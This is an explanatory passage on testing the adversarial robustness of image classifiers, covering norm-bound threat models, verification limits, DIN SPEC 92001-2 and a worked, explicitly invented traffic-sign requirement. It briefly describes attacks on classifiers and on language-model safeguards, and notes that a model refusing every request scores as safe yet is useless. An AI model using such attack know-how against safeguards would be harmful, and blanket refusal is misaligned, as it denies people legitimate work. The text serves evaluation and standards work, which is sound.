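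Each round multiplies the estimate by a tenth, so estimating a failure rate of one in a billion takes about nine rounds. Because the method needs only the network's scores, it works on networks of almost any design.

The result is a probability that depends on the chosen distribution of perturbations, such as uniform noise within the budget. It is useful for comparing networks or estimating reliability under sensor noise that resembles that distribution. It gives no guarantee against an optimiser, which does not draw perturbations at random.

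A very low failure rate under random noise does not prove that no small perturbation works. A single gradient step within 8/255 fooled the earlier linear classifier with 150,528 inputs. Yet uniform noise within the same budget changes that classifier's answer with a probability below 10⁻³⁰'⁰⁰⁰, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers. A test standard that accepted "less than one failure in a billion" would therefore pass it.

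### What a proof covers

Most image proofs hold only around the images checked. A certified accuracy of 66% means that a verifier found proofs around 66% of the test images, and a new photograph of a sign needs a new check. Smoothing and Lipschitz networks can compute a radius for each new image while in use, but the radius doesn't show whether the answer is correct. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers can state a rule for a whole range of flight situations and prove it for all of them at once. Nobody has a comparable description of "all photographs of a stop sign" in terms of pixel values.

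Verification also restricts the choice of network. Exact tools work best on small or specially trained networks, and the billion-parameter Lipschitz networks need layers designed for the purpose. Even when a network is suitable, verification can take a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the CIFAR-10 networks from one training method at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change their comparison of methods. A requirement for certified accuracy, whether it follows ISO/IEC 24029-2 on formal methods or another document, should therefore state the verifier, its version, the hardware and the time limit.

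Finally, most proofs treat the network as a calculation with exact real numbers, while computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a processor adds its terms. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues exploited such errors to build networks that a mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified as robust.

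The competition organisers had to change their rules because of rounding. They used to accept counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small margin, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample to the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software version. If the output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but its counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the outcomes of borderline cases can still depend on the details of the arithmetic.

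Some verifiers account for rounding. PyRAT's developers, for example, say its bounds remain valid under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. But manufacturers often compress a network to 8-bit numbers before installing it in a car or camera, which changes its weights as well as its rounding. A proof for the original network does not automatically apply to the compressed one, so a laboratory has to verify the version the manufacturer installs.

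## Whether a norm bound describes the real danger (from 2018)

A robust accuracy or a proof covers only the perturbations that the tester allows. These usually form a norm ball, which contains every input within a distance ε of the original in a chosen norm. Goodfellow and colleagues chose L∞ in 2014 because digital sensors do not record changes below a certain size in each pixel. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called this choice reasonable but arbitrary. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reported that well over fifty papers on defences had used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test image, adds a perturbation within the ball, and wins if the model gets the image wrong. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face these restrictions.

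### What attackers are free to do

They grouped attackers by what the altered input has to achieve:

| The input must | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | None found |
| Keep the content of a given original | Someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Look unsuspicious | A banned person walks past a face-recognition camera and human guards |
| Carry a certain kind of content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
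| Meet no condition | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A small norm ball fits best where the input has to look identical to the original, and the team could not find a real product or service whose attackers needed that. The person streaming the boxing match, for example, can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind the altered picture.

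Gilmer and colleagues made the same objection to the stop-sign example, which many papers use. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind blows them down.

They also attacked the hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ bound of 0.3. They changed only background pixels that were at least a short distance from the pen strokes, but allowed those pixels to change by any amount. The digits stayed legible, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of how it worked.

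In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the model misclassifies one. Adversarial training can make this easier, because it tends to raise the error rate on such images. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, an attacker would need about 8 images on average, compared with 21 against the version without adversarial training.

### Norms and human perception

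A norm limit can exclude changes that people barely notice. Slightly shifting and rotating a CIFAR-10 image can change more than 3,000 of its 3,072 values, some by most of their possible range. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L∞ perturbations are still vulnerable to such small shifts and rotations.

A norm bound can also include changes that alter what people see. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested this with 399 participants in three online studies, one for each norm. Each participant labelled 25 images from one of three sets: unaltered images, images altered to fool only a network, or images altered to fool both the network and people. The two altered sets were about equally far from the originals.

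| Norm and data | Size of change | People's accuracy, unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the most striking, because changing about 35 well-chosen pixels turned one digit into another. The CIFAR-10 results are less damaging to current practice because they use larger budgets. The L∞ budget of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and the L2 budget of 6 is twelve times the one RobustBench uses. Sharif and colleagues concede that people might not be fooled at lower budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues later estimated that people classify about 90% of attacked images correctly at 8/255, which suggests that the problem is smaller at that budget but still exists.

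### Models that resist too much

If a permitted change turns a 3 into a 5, a model that still answers "3" is wrong, but a robustness test counts it as right. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this excessive invariance. Starting from an image x that the model f classifies correctly, they look for an altered image x′ that meets three conditions:

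- f(x′) = f(x), so the model's answer stays the same
- people assign x′ to a different class from x
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Researchers tested whether changes within a norm budget could make people read an MNIST digit as a different one. For each digit, an algorithm looked for the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, 21% of the automatic changes and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

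The team then tested a classifier mathematically proven to be 87% accurate at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatic images made with that budget, its label matched the original 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier's label would stay the same even where it should have changed.

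Adversarial training made this failure more common. On the images from successful attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained against PGD at that budget never agreed with them. The samples were small and contained only handwritten digits, so the evidence for photographs is less direct. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image data set on which networks had become robust to large perturbations.

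A network can learn to be too insensitive to changes in its input if the training data contain a feature that predicts the label and is hard to perturb. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well, although it has little to do with what makes an 8. A perturbation budget of 0.4 hardly changes this number because nearly all the pixels are close to black or white. A network that relies on it therefore looks very robust, and ordinary test images do not expose the mistake.

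A better measure of distance would help, but designing a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled one. Sharif and colleagues recommend studies with people instead. A standard could require such a study before fixing a budget, provided that the study includes images designed to change people's answers. The L0 budget would have passed a study that used only ordinary adversarial images, because people still scored 97% on them.

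### Changes that nobody trained for

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tests whether training against one kind of perturbation protects a model from others. It defines an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer did not know about and that leaves the true label unchanged. The test uses six attacks: L1 perturbations, warping, changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image, fog, snow, and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. An optimiser sets the details, such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes.

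They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and scored each network against each attack:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack)

If a network's six accuracies add up to 200 points and those of specially trained networks add up to 400, its score is 50. The unforeseen score in the table is the average over the six attacks. Training budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale.

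| Training | Ordinary accuracy | L∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the L∞ training budget from 4 to 16 improved the L∞ score by 17 points but lowered both ordinary accuracy and the unforeseen score. A laboratory that tested only L∞ would have preferred the network that did worse on the other two measures.

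The same table contains the best evidence for training within a norm ball. All the hardened networks did far better against unforeseen attacks than the ordinary one, and L2 training raised the score from 14.0 to 50.7. It helped even against warping and snow, which look nothing like L2 noise, though not against fog. But 50.7 is well below the 80 to 90 or more that training against a particular attack achieves. Training against L∞ and L2 together took twice as much computation and added only 0.2 points.

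### Whether attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They found no incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that they could trace to adversarial examples. They also examined data on some 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

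They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. At Facebook, spam has to pass several layers of checks, and only a few items reach the layer where deep learning matters most. Facebook also delays its response, so an attacker cannot easily learn from it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise object that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is part of a larger system.

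Attacks that take little effort can do measurable damage. Apruzzese (2022) tested 12 kinds of evasion against phishing detectors. The realistic ones reduced detection by 3–10%, though some detectors were immune to the most realistic attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. The phishing data could not settle the question because they covered only 9,000 pages about which the detector was uncertain. If an attacker had used an optimiser to make the detector confident that a page was legitimate, that page would not have been included. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection, still cites the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients.

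An attacker can also optimise without gradients, for example with Square Attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would otherwise follow much the same strategy as one who uses gradients. A laboratory gradient attack can therefore stand in for a patient attacker who can query the system many times, but it is a poor substitute for someone who gets one attempt and can change the input freely.

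### The case for the norm ball

The main advantage of a norm ball is that nobody has to judge each altered image. If the budget is small enough, every image inside the ball has the original's label, so a tester can check millions of them automatically. A test with fog or cropping also needs a rule for when the object has become unrecognisable. A norm ball is also a short formula that two laboratories can apply identically, and the proofs in the previous section depend on such a formula.

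Bounds in some norms preserve labels better than bounds in others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compares MNIST digits from different classes, including a 7 and a 9 that are 3.21 apart in L2. Changing each of the 7's 784 pixels by 0.3 moves it 8.4 in L2, so the noisy 7 is farther from the original than the 9 is. In L∞, the noisy 7 is correctly closer, at 0.3 compared with 0.996 for the 9. The handmade digits of Tramèr and colleagues show that L∞ also fails when the bound is large enough.

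Defenders also regard robustness within the ball as a minimum. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen attacker as one who can make every change the model trained against, and others. The worst-case loss against this attacker is at least as high as the worst-case loss inside the ball, so a model that fails inside the ball also fails against this attacker. The argument is sound for an attacker who uploads image files and controls every pixel. It is weaker for a road sign, because an attacker with a sticker cannot produce most of the perturbations in an L∞ ball.

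A model's errors inside the norm ball matter even without an attacker. If faint noise makes a model classify a stop sign as a yield sign, the model relies on something other than the sign's shape and lettering, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs does not reveal this. Gilmer and colleagues themselves write that errors found by an optimiser "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible".

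Goodfellow, who co-wrote that paper, disagreed with part of it. Gilmer's other co-authors thought that a model with more errors overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that it also matters whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. The fast gradient sign method picks out a single point near each image, a negligible share of all possible inputs, yet undefended models usually get that point wrong. Goodfellow therefore proposed weighing ordinary and robust accuracy by how often an attacker is present. If q is the share of inputs that come from an attacker who stays within the ball, then

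accuracy in use = (1 − q) · ordinary accuracy + q · robust accuracy

If the best conventional CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is assumed to fail on every attacked image, the best hardened model is better when q, the share of images attacked, exceeds about 7.3%. Gilmer and colleagues give a similar figure, 7.1%, for one defence of their time. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 0.8%. Attacks might be that common at a bank that checks identity photographs, but almost certainly not in a phone app that sorts holiday pictures.

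### When the score becomes the goal

In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) distinguish a requirement, such as robustness, from a specification that measures part of it, such as accuracy within an L∞ ball. Specification overfitting occurs when developers improve the measured score but make the system worse at meeting the requirement or at its main task. The networks of Kang and colleagues are an example, because training against larger L∞ perturbations improved their L∞ score but reduced their ordinary accuracy and their resistance to other changes.

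Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured an additional property of this kind. In 62 of them, the researchers tried to improve the score, and in 48 they checked how this affected other measures. But 59 papers gave no advice on how developers should use the score. The lack of advice would matter more once a score had legal consequences, as it could under the EU's AI Act.

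Specification overfitting is a reason not to rely on any single score. A fog test would have the same problem if developers trained for it, and Kang and colleagues therefore advise against training on their six attacks before using them as a test. A standard could combine a norm-bounded score with a minimum accuracy on unaltered inputs and a test using changes that the developer does not know in advance. But secrecy makes results harder to repeat, because two laboratories may pick changes of different difficulty. A compromise would be to publish a large family of changes and randomly draw each product's test cases from it.

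### Text, tables and language models

For many kinds of input, no norm is a plausible measure of similarity. Adding the single word "not" to "the brakes are safe" reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it.

Tabular data pose a different problem because the columns use different units. A loan application might list income in euros, age in years, and whether the applicant has defaulted before, coded as 0 or 1. An L∞ budget of 1 allows income to change by one euro, age by one year, and the default record to be reversed. Rescaling the columns makes them comparable, but the test result then depends on the scales the tester chose. Columns can also constrain each other. The total traffic in a network connection has to match the number and size of its packets, so changing one value alone may describe a connection that cannot exist. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based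 Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives such constraints as a reason gradient attacks are less feasible against intrusion detectors.

Malware has to keep working, but its author can otherwise rewrite it freely. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that the author would try to change as few of the detector's measurements as possible. For tables and programs, a standard can replace the norm with a list of permitted edits and a check that the result is still a valid record or a working program. Laboratories can repeat such a test, but it misses any edit not on the list.

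With language models, even the original input loses its role. An image classifier should give different answers for a cat and a dog, so researchers limited the perturbation to keep the correct answer fixed. But a language model should not produce dangerous instructions for any input, so there is no original that the attacker has to stay close to. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate:

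- "Harmful" has no formal definition, and some harmful outputs reveal no weakness. A user can ask a model to repeat a harmful text that the user already has.
- Text changes in whole words or word fragments, so gradients are a much poorer guide than they are for pixels. Rando and colleagues report that people still found stronger attacks than automated searches did.
- Testers often use another language model to judge the outputs, and that judge makes mistakes. A defence that filters outputs with a similar model can get a near-perfect score while missing the same cases as the judge.
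- A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe by this measure and useless. Developers also update their models without notice, so a published score may describe a version that nobody can test any more.

Adaptive testing has also defeated many language-model defences that had looked strong in their developers' own tests.

Rando and colleagues call robustness within a norm ball a "toy" problem and point out that it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. A critic can take this as a reason to stop setting it as a target, but the norm ball also made the slow progress measurable, and language-model safety has no comparable measure.

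### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would compare test scores with how models perform in service. A social network with several image filters could measure each filter's ordinary accuracy, its robust accuracy within a norm ball and its score on unforeseen changes, then count how many prohibited images got past each filter in a year. Reviewers would have to check a random sample of accepted images, since checking only suspicious ones would repeat the weakness of the phishing data. If filters with higher norm-bounded scores let fewer prohibited images through than others with the same ordinary accuracy, the norm ball would be a useful specification even if no attacker had computed a gradient. If only the score on unforeseen changes predicted the failures, the critics would be right about what to test.

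A randomised trial would be more convincing. The operator could send a random half of all uploads to a hardened filter and the rest to a conventional one, keep the other safeguards unchanged, and compare how many images each filter misses and how many false alarms it raises.

Copyright filters allow a more direct test of Gilmer and colleagues' claim, because the operator often has the original video. The operator could measure the L∞ and L2 distances between the original and each pirated copy that got through, and publish the share that fell within the perturbation limits usually used in research.

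## The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 (2020) and a worked requirement

In December 2020, while researchers still disagreed about norm bounds, the German institute DIN published DIN SPEC 92001-2, a 43-page document in English on the robustness of AI software that is free to download.

DIN SPEC 92001-2 is a consortium specification, not a full German standard. A temporary group wrote it in 18 months, and according to the OECD catalogue, the authors named in the foreword also approved it. DIN's *Robust AI*, a short summary of the document, lists 20 participating organisations, including Bosch, Microsoft's German subsidiary, the testing company TÜV Süd Auto Service and the research centre DFKI.

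The Berlin start-up neurocat initiated the project. It advises industrial companies on reliable AI and supplies software that automatically checks AI applications, according to dSPACE (2021), a maker of vehicle simulation systems that bought a stake in neurocat that October. neurocat therefore stood to gain if more companies had to test for robustness, though the group also included companies that would have to pay for such tests.

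### One of three quality pillars

Part 1 of the series, from April 2019, sets out a general framework for the quality of AI software. DIN's *Ensuring AI quality* lists the framework's three pillars as functionality and performance, robustness, and comprehensibility. DIN announced Part 2 under the title "Quality Requirements", but the published version covers only robustness. A later Part 3 covers explainability.

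The series applies to AI modules, which Wang and colleagues describe as software modules consisting of AI algorithms, so it covers a car's traffic-sign classifier but not the car itself. Part 1 classes a module as high-risk if its use affects safety, security, privacy or ethics. DIN lists automatic image classification as an example of a low-risk use, but a traffic-sign classifier is high-risk because its errors can cause a crash.

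Part 2 divides robustness by the cause of the failure. One half of its specific requirements covers optimised perturbations, and the other covers natural noise and other defects in the data. Wang and colleagues report that the specification treats optimised perturbations as a security concern, because attackers keep adapting to defences, and treats noise and data defects as a safety concern. It groups shifts and rotations of an image with natural noise.

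That placement suits a sign bent by the wind. It fits less well when an attacker turns the sign to the exact angle at which the classifier fails, because the type of change is natural but an optimiser has picked the angle. An organisation that assigns the two halves to different teams should ensure that one team tests the worst rotation as well as typical ones.

The division can also mean that nobody does adversarial testing. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), some of whom work at Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, cite Part 2 for the two kinds of robustness. They set adversarial robustness aside as mainly a security matter, because a machinery risk assessment needs the probability of a failure, which tests with random noise can estimate. That limit is reasonable for one study, but if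 a manufacturer's safety engineers reason the same way and its security engineers check only passwords and networks, nobody tests the classifier against adversarial attacks.

### The clauses on adversarial attacks

According to DIN, Part 2 contains 53 technical requirements, sorted into priority categories. DIN also describes the content as guidelines and recommendations, so a "requirement" here can be weaker than a mandatory "shall" in an ISO standard. A supplier who says a product follows DIN SPEC 92001-2 should therefore list which of the 53 requirements it meets, with their priorities.

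The adversarial half has five clauses. Their approximate lengths follow from the page numbers in DIN's table of contents:

| Clause | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3.1 | Scope, context and criteria | less than a page |
| 5.3.2 | Threat model analysis | 2 pages |
| 5.3.3 | Likelihood and impact analysis | 5 pages |
| 5.3.4 | Robustness evaluation | 2 pages |
| 5.3.5 | Mitigations | 3 pages |

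DIN describes these as steps in a risk-management process:

1. Under scope, context and criteria, the organisation develops general requirements for its own AI risks.
2. The threat model analysis begins the risk assessment.
3. The likelihood and impact analysis considers how probable an attack is and what harm it would do.
4. The robustness evaluation completes the risk assessment. It is empirical, so it relies on tests and not on argument alone.
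5. The organisation then uses the test results to choose mitigations, such as defences against particular attacks or measures that make the module more robust in general.

The longest clause concerns the step with the least evidence behind it. The phishing studies of Apruzzese and colleagues showed that nobody has good figures on how often real attackers use optimisation. The half of the document on natural perturbations repeats the same five headings in about nine pages. It includes a "threat model analysis", although natural causes such as rain have no goals.

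For the whole process, DIN also recommends that developers and operators sort their modules into risk categories and put more work into the riskier ones. They should carry out the steps in digital, simulated or physical settings, or in several of these, depending on where the module will operate. For a road sign, a digital test alters stored photographs, a simulated test renders the altered sign in a virtual street, and a physical test puts a printed sticker on a real sign.

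### An invented traffic-sign classifier

The following example is an illustration. The carmaker does not exist, and none of the numbers come from DIN SPEC 92001-2.

**Scope, context and criteria.** The carmaker wants to install a classifier that assigns each sign to one of 43 classes of German traffic sign. A separate detector finds the sign in the camera image and passes on a crop of 48 by 48 pixels. The car compares the classifier's answer with a digital map and adjusts its speed. Since an error can make the car drive too fast, the module is high-risk. The carmaker decides that no more than 3% of attacked signs may make the car drive incorrectly.

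**Threat model analysis.** The team considers three attackers:

- A vandal puts an ordinary sticker on a sign, without knowing anything about the classifier.
- A specialist buys the car, extracts the network from its computer and calculates a sticker pattern that fools it.
- An intruder gains control of the connection between camera and classifier and can change every pixel.

The specialist might want the car to drive through a junction. The Lamarr Institute, a German AI research centre, gives an example in which a slight computed change makes a network classify a stop sign as a priority-road sign.

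Only the intruder can add faint noise to the whole image, and someone with that much control could replace the picture. An L∞ test therefore does not closely match any of the three attackers. The team keeps it as a minimum check, because laboratories can repeat it exactly, and plans a separate requirement for stickers. Stickers need their own test even if no specialist designs them. Berghoff and colleagues tested their two traffic-sign networks with a single generic sticker, varying its position, size and angle, and found that robustness was "very low indeed".

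In the likelihood and impact analysis, the team can only rank the attackers because it has no incident statistics. Vandals are common, but their stickers fool the classifier only by luck. A pattern computed by one of the rare specialists may work on every car with the same network.

The impact depends on the rest of the car. Suppose the map check catches nine out of ten misread signs and the attack has no effect on the map. The carmaker's limit of 3% then determines how often the classifier may fail under attack:

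share of attacked signs misread × share the map check misses = 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

The classifier may misread up to 30% of attacked signs, so its accuracy under attack has to exceed 70%. If the map check caught only eight out of ten misreadings, the same limit would require 85% accuracy. The calculation underestimates the risk at roadworks, because the map does not show temporary speed limits. An attacker who knows this will choose those signs, so the carmaker would need a stricter threshold for them or another safeguard.

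To evaluate robustness, the laboratory first runs the digital test, which needs little enough computation to cover a thousand signs. It then simulates sticker attacks at different distances and in different lighting, and tries the most successful patterns on a test track.

**Mitigations.** If the classifier fails, the carmaker can train it on attacked images (adversarial training) or require several camera frames to agree before the car reacts. Adversarial training would probably make the classifier somewhat less accurate on unmodified photographs, so the laboratory has to repeat the tests on those too. Any retraining produces a new network, so the old results no longer apply.

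### The requirement in full

This is the carmaker's requirement for the digital test, with the seven parts that two laboratories need to reach the same verdict:

> The version of the traffic-sign classifier that the carmaker installs in the vehicle shall correctly classify more than 70% of signs under the attacks in item 5, and the laboratory shall show this at 95% confidence.
>
> 1. **Performance measure.** The measure is robust accuracy, the share of sampled signs that survive. A sign survives only if the classifier reads it correctly without an attack and after every attack in item 5.
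> 2. **Input domain.** The domain covers signs of the 43 classes on German public roads, at distances of 10 to 60 metres, by day and by night. The production camera takes the photographs and the production detector crops them.
> 3. **Perturbation set.** The attacker may make any change to the cropped image with an L∞ size of at most 4/255, where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and must stay in that range.
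> 4. **Attacker assumptions.** The attacker wants any wrong answer and has the network's parameters, its gradients and a full description of its defences.
> 5. **Test procedure.** The laboratory runs the standard version of AutoAttack and archives the software. It then spends ten working days designing an adaptive attack for this classifier and runs it on every sign that survived. It keeps all the altered images that caused errors.
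> 6. **Sample.** The laboratory draws 1,000 different signs at random from the input domain and uses one photograph of each. The developer does not see them before the test.
> 7. **Acceptance threshold.** The classifier passes if at least 725 of the 1,000 signs survive, and fails otherwise. The result lapses after two years, or earlier if the carmaker changes the network.

Keeping the altered images makes failures easy to check. A second laboratory can run the classifier on them and confirm the wrong answers, even if it would have designed a different adaptive attack. A pass is harder to reproduce, because another team might find a stronger attack in the same ten days.

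The budget of 4/255 is the most arbitrary number in the requirement. Siedel and colleagues suggest deriving a budget from the data, though they do this for random noise. They find the two closest images of different classes and take half the distance between them. Noise within that limit can never make images of two classes coincide, so a classifier can in principle label every noisy image correctly. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair is 54/255 apart in L∞, which gives a budget of 27/255.

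That is more than three times the usual 8/255, and too large for an attacker who optimises the perturbation. In the study by Sharif and colleagues, people misread most CIFAR-10 images after changes of a similar size that were designed to fool them. The distance between stored images does not show when a person would start to see something else. For a sign classifier, the carmaker would do better to show people attacked signs at several perturbation budgets and choose one at which they still read nearly all the signs correctly.

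### Why 725 signs and not 700

A classifier that stays correct under attack on 700 of 1,000 signs has a measured accuracy of 70%, but another random sample might have given 680 or 720. The laboratory therefore asks how well a classifier that just misses the requirement could score by luck.

Suppose its true accuracy under the attacks is exactly 70%. The number of survivors among 1,000 signs then follows a binomial distribution with

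mean = 1,000 × 0.7 = 700

standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 14.5

A normally distributed value exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time. Here that limit is 700 + 1.645 × 14.5 ≈ 724. In the exact binomial calculation, the classifier would reach 724 about 5.2% of the time and 725 about 4.5%, so 725 is the lowest count that keeps the risk of passing by luck below 5%.

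The extra margin shrinks as the sample grows:

| Signs tested | Survivors needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78 | 78.0% |
| 300 | 224 | 74.7% |
| 1,000 | 725 | 72.5% |
| 12,630 | 8,927 | 70.7% |

This rule protects the public but puts developers at a disadvantage. A classifier with a true accuracy of 72% meets the requirement but fails the test about 62% of the time. A classifier needs a true accuracy of about 74.2% to have a 90% chance of passing. A developer whose classifier is close to the required accuracy therefore has good reason to pay for a larger sample.

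The 5% risk applies to a single attempt. If a developer may submit the same 70% classifier five times, each time with a new sample, the chance that it passes at least once rises to about 20%. The carmaker should add a rule that limits repeat tests or raises the threshold for them.

The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent. Suppose the laboratory saves effort by taking 20 video frames of each of 50 signs. The frames of one sign look alike, so the classifier tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. If the results for two frames of the same sign have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction is

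1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95

The 1,000 frames provide about as much statistical information as 95 independent signs, so the classifier would need to score roughly 78% instead of 72.5% to pass. Item 6 therefore allows only one photograph per sign.

The sample is also small for checking a single class. With 43 equally common classes, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 23 stop signs. To show accuracy above 70% on stop signs alone, the classifier would have to get at least 21 of the 23 right under attack. It would be better to draw 300 stop signs separately and require the classifier to get at least 224 right under attack.

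### What the specification decides and what it leaves open

An organisation that follows DIN SPEC 92001-2 analyses threats before it tests, considers optimised and natural perturbations separately, and bases its defences on test results. Without the threat analysis, a team would probably have run the L∞ test and not considered stickers.

DIN SPEC 92001-2 leaves each organisation to develop requirements for its own risks, and neither DIN's summary nor the clause headings point to a particular norm, perturbation budget, attack or pass threshold. A document for companies in every sector could hardly set one, since a pixel budget such as 4/255 has no meaning for a loan application. Two carmakers could therefore follow the same five steps with the same classifier, and one might require 70% accuracy at 4/255 while the other required only 50% at 1/255. A buyer who sees only "developed in accordance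 with DIN SPEC 92001-2" cannot tell which requirement was applied.

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) describe the minimum an auditor needs to know to judge such a claim: what the organisation tested, under which conditions, and what result counts as acceptable. They drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and put them to 128 practitioners, who agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of their ratings. The team has not yet tried the requirements in a real audit.

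The practitioners' comments also led to a requirement on outside components and suppliers. If the carmaker buys the sign classifier's network from a supplier who refuses to hand over its parameters, the laboratory cannot carry out item 5. The carmaker therefore has to secure access to the parameters in the purchase contract, before it knows whether the classifier will pass.

Owotogbe and colleagues also stress that evidence gathered under one condition does not establish robustness under another. If the carmaker's model passes at an L∞ budget of 4/255, that result does not measure its robustness to stickers, fog or a budget of 8/255.

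It also does not limit what a stronger attack can do within 4/255. The 95% confidence covers the sampling error from drawing 1,000 signs, not the choice of attacks. Suppose 725 signs survive, and a year later someone publishes an attack that fools the classifier on another 100 of them. Robust accuracy on the sample is then at most 62.5%, although the laboratory made no mistake and its statement about the original attacks is still true. Testing a million signs would not have helped, because an attack score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A robustness proof for each surviving sign would rule out such attacks, but in the 2026 verification competition no tool proved robustness for any of the traffic-sign problems.

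The carmaker's figure of 3% wrong driving has the same limitation, since it holds only if attackers are no better than the laboratory. At 62.5% accuracy, the classifier misreads 37.5% of attacked signs. With the same map check, the share of signs that lead to wrong driving rises to 3.75%, which is above the carmaker's limit.

### Use and later work

DIN's catalogue still lists the December 2020 edition of the specification as current. In that same year, AutoAttack appeared and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, so an organisation that follows the specification today has to look elsewhere for current attack methods.

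Researchers have used the specification mainly for its vocabulary. Siedel et al. and Wang et al. both cite its distinction between adversarial and corruption robustness. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on certifying machine learning, lists both parts of DIN SPEC 92001 among standardisation projects. Evidence that companies apply the specification is harder to find. The OECD catalogue lets users describe their experience with it, but shows no use cases.

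DIN has since published documents on related subjects. DIN/TS 92004, a pre-standard from July 2024, covers identifying and analysing AI risks throughout a system's life and is available free from DIN's distributor, DIN Media. DIN SPEC 91527, published in December 2025 (DIN, 2025), covers monitoring AI systems in operation, but its title restricts it to "non-adversarial" losses of performance. A monitor built to that specification might detect a dirty lens, but an attack on a few signs would be outside its scope.

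The newest one, *DIN SPEC 92006* (Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the sign classifier's problem because it sets out requirements for AI testing tools. A count of 725 surviving signs depends on the attack software as much as on the classifier, since a faulty attack fools the classifier on fewer signs.

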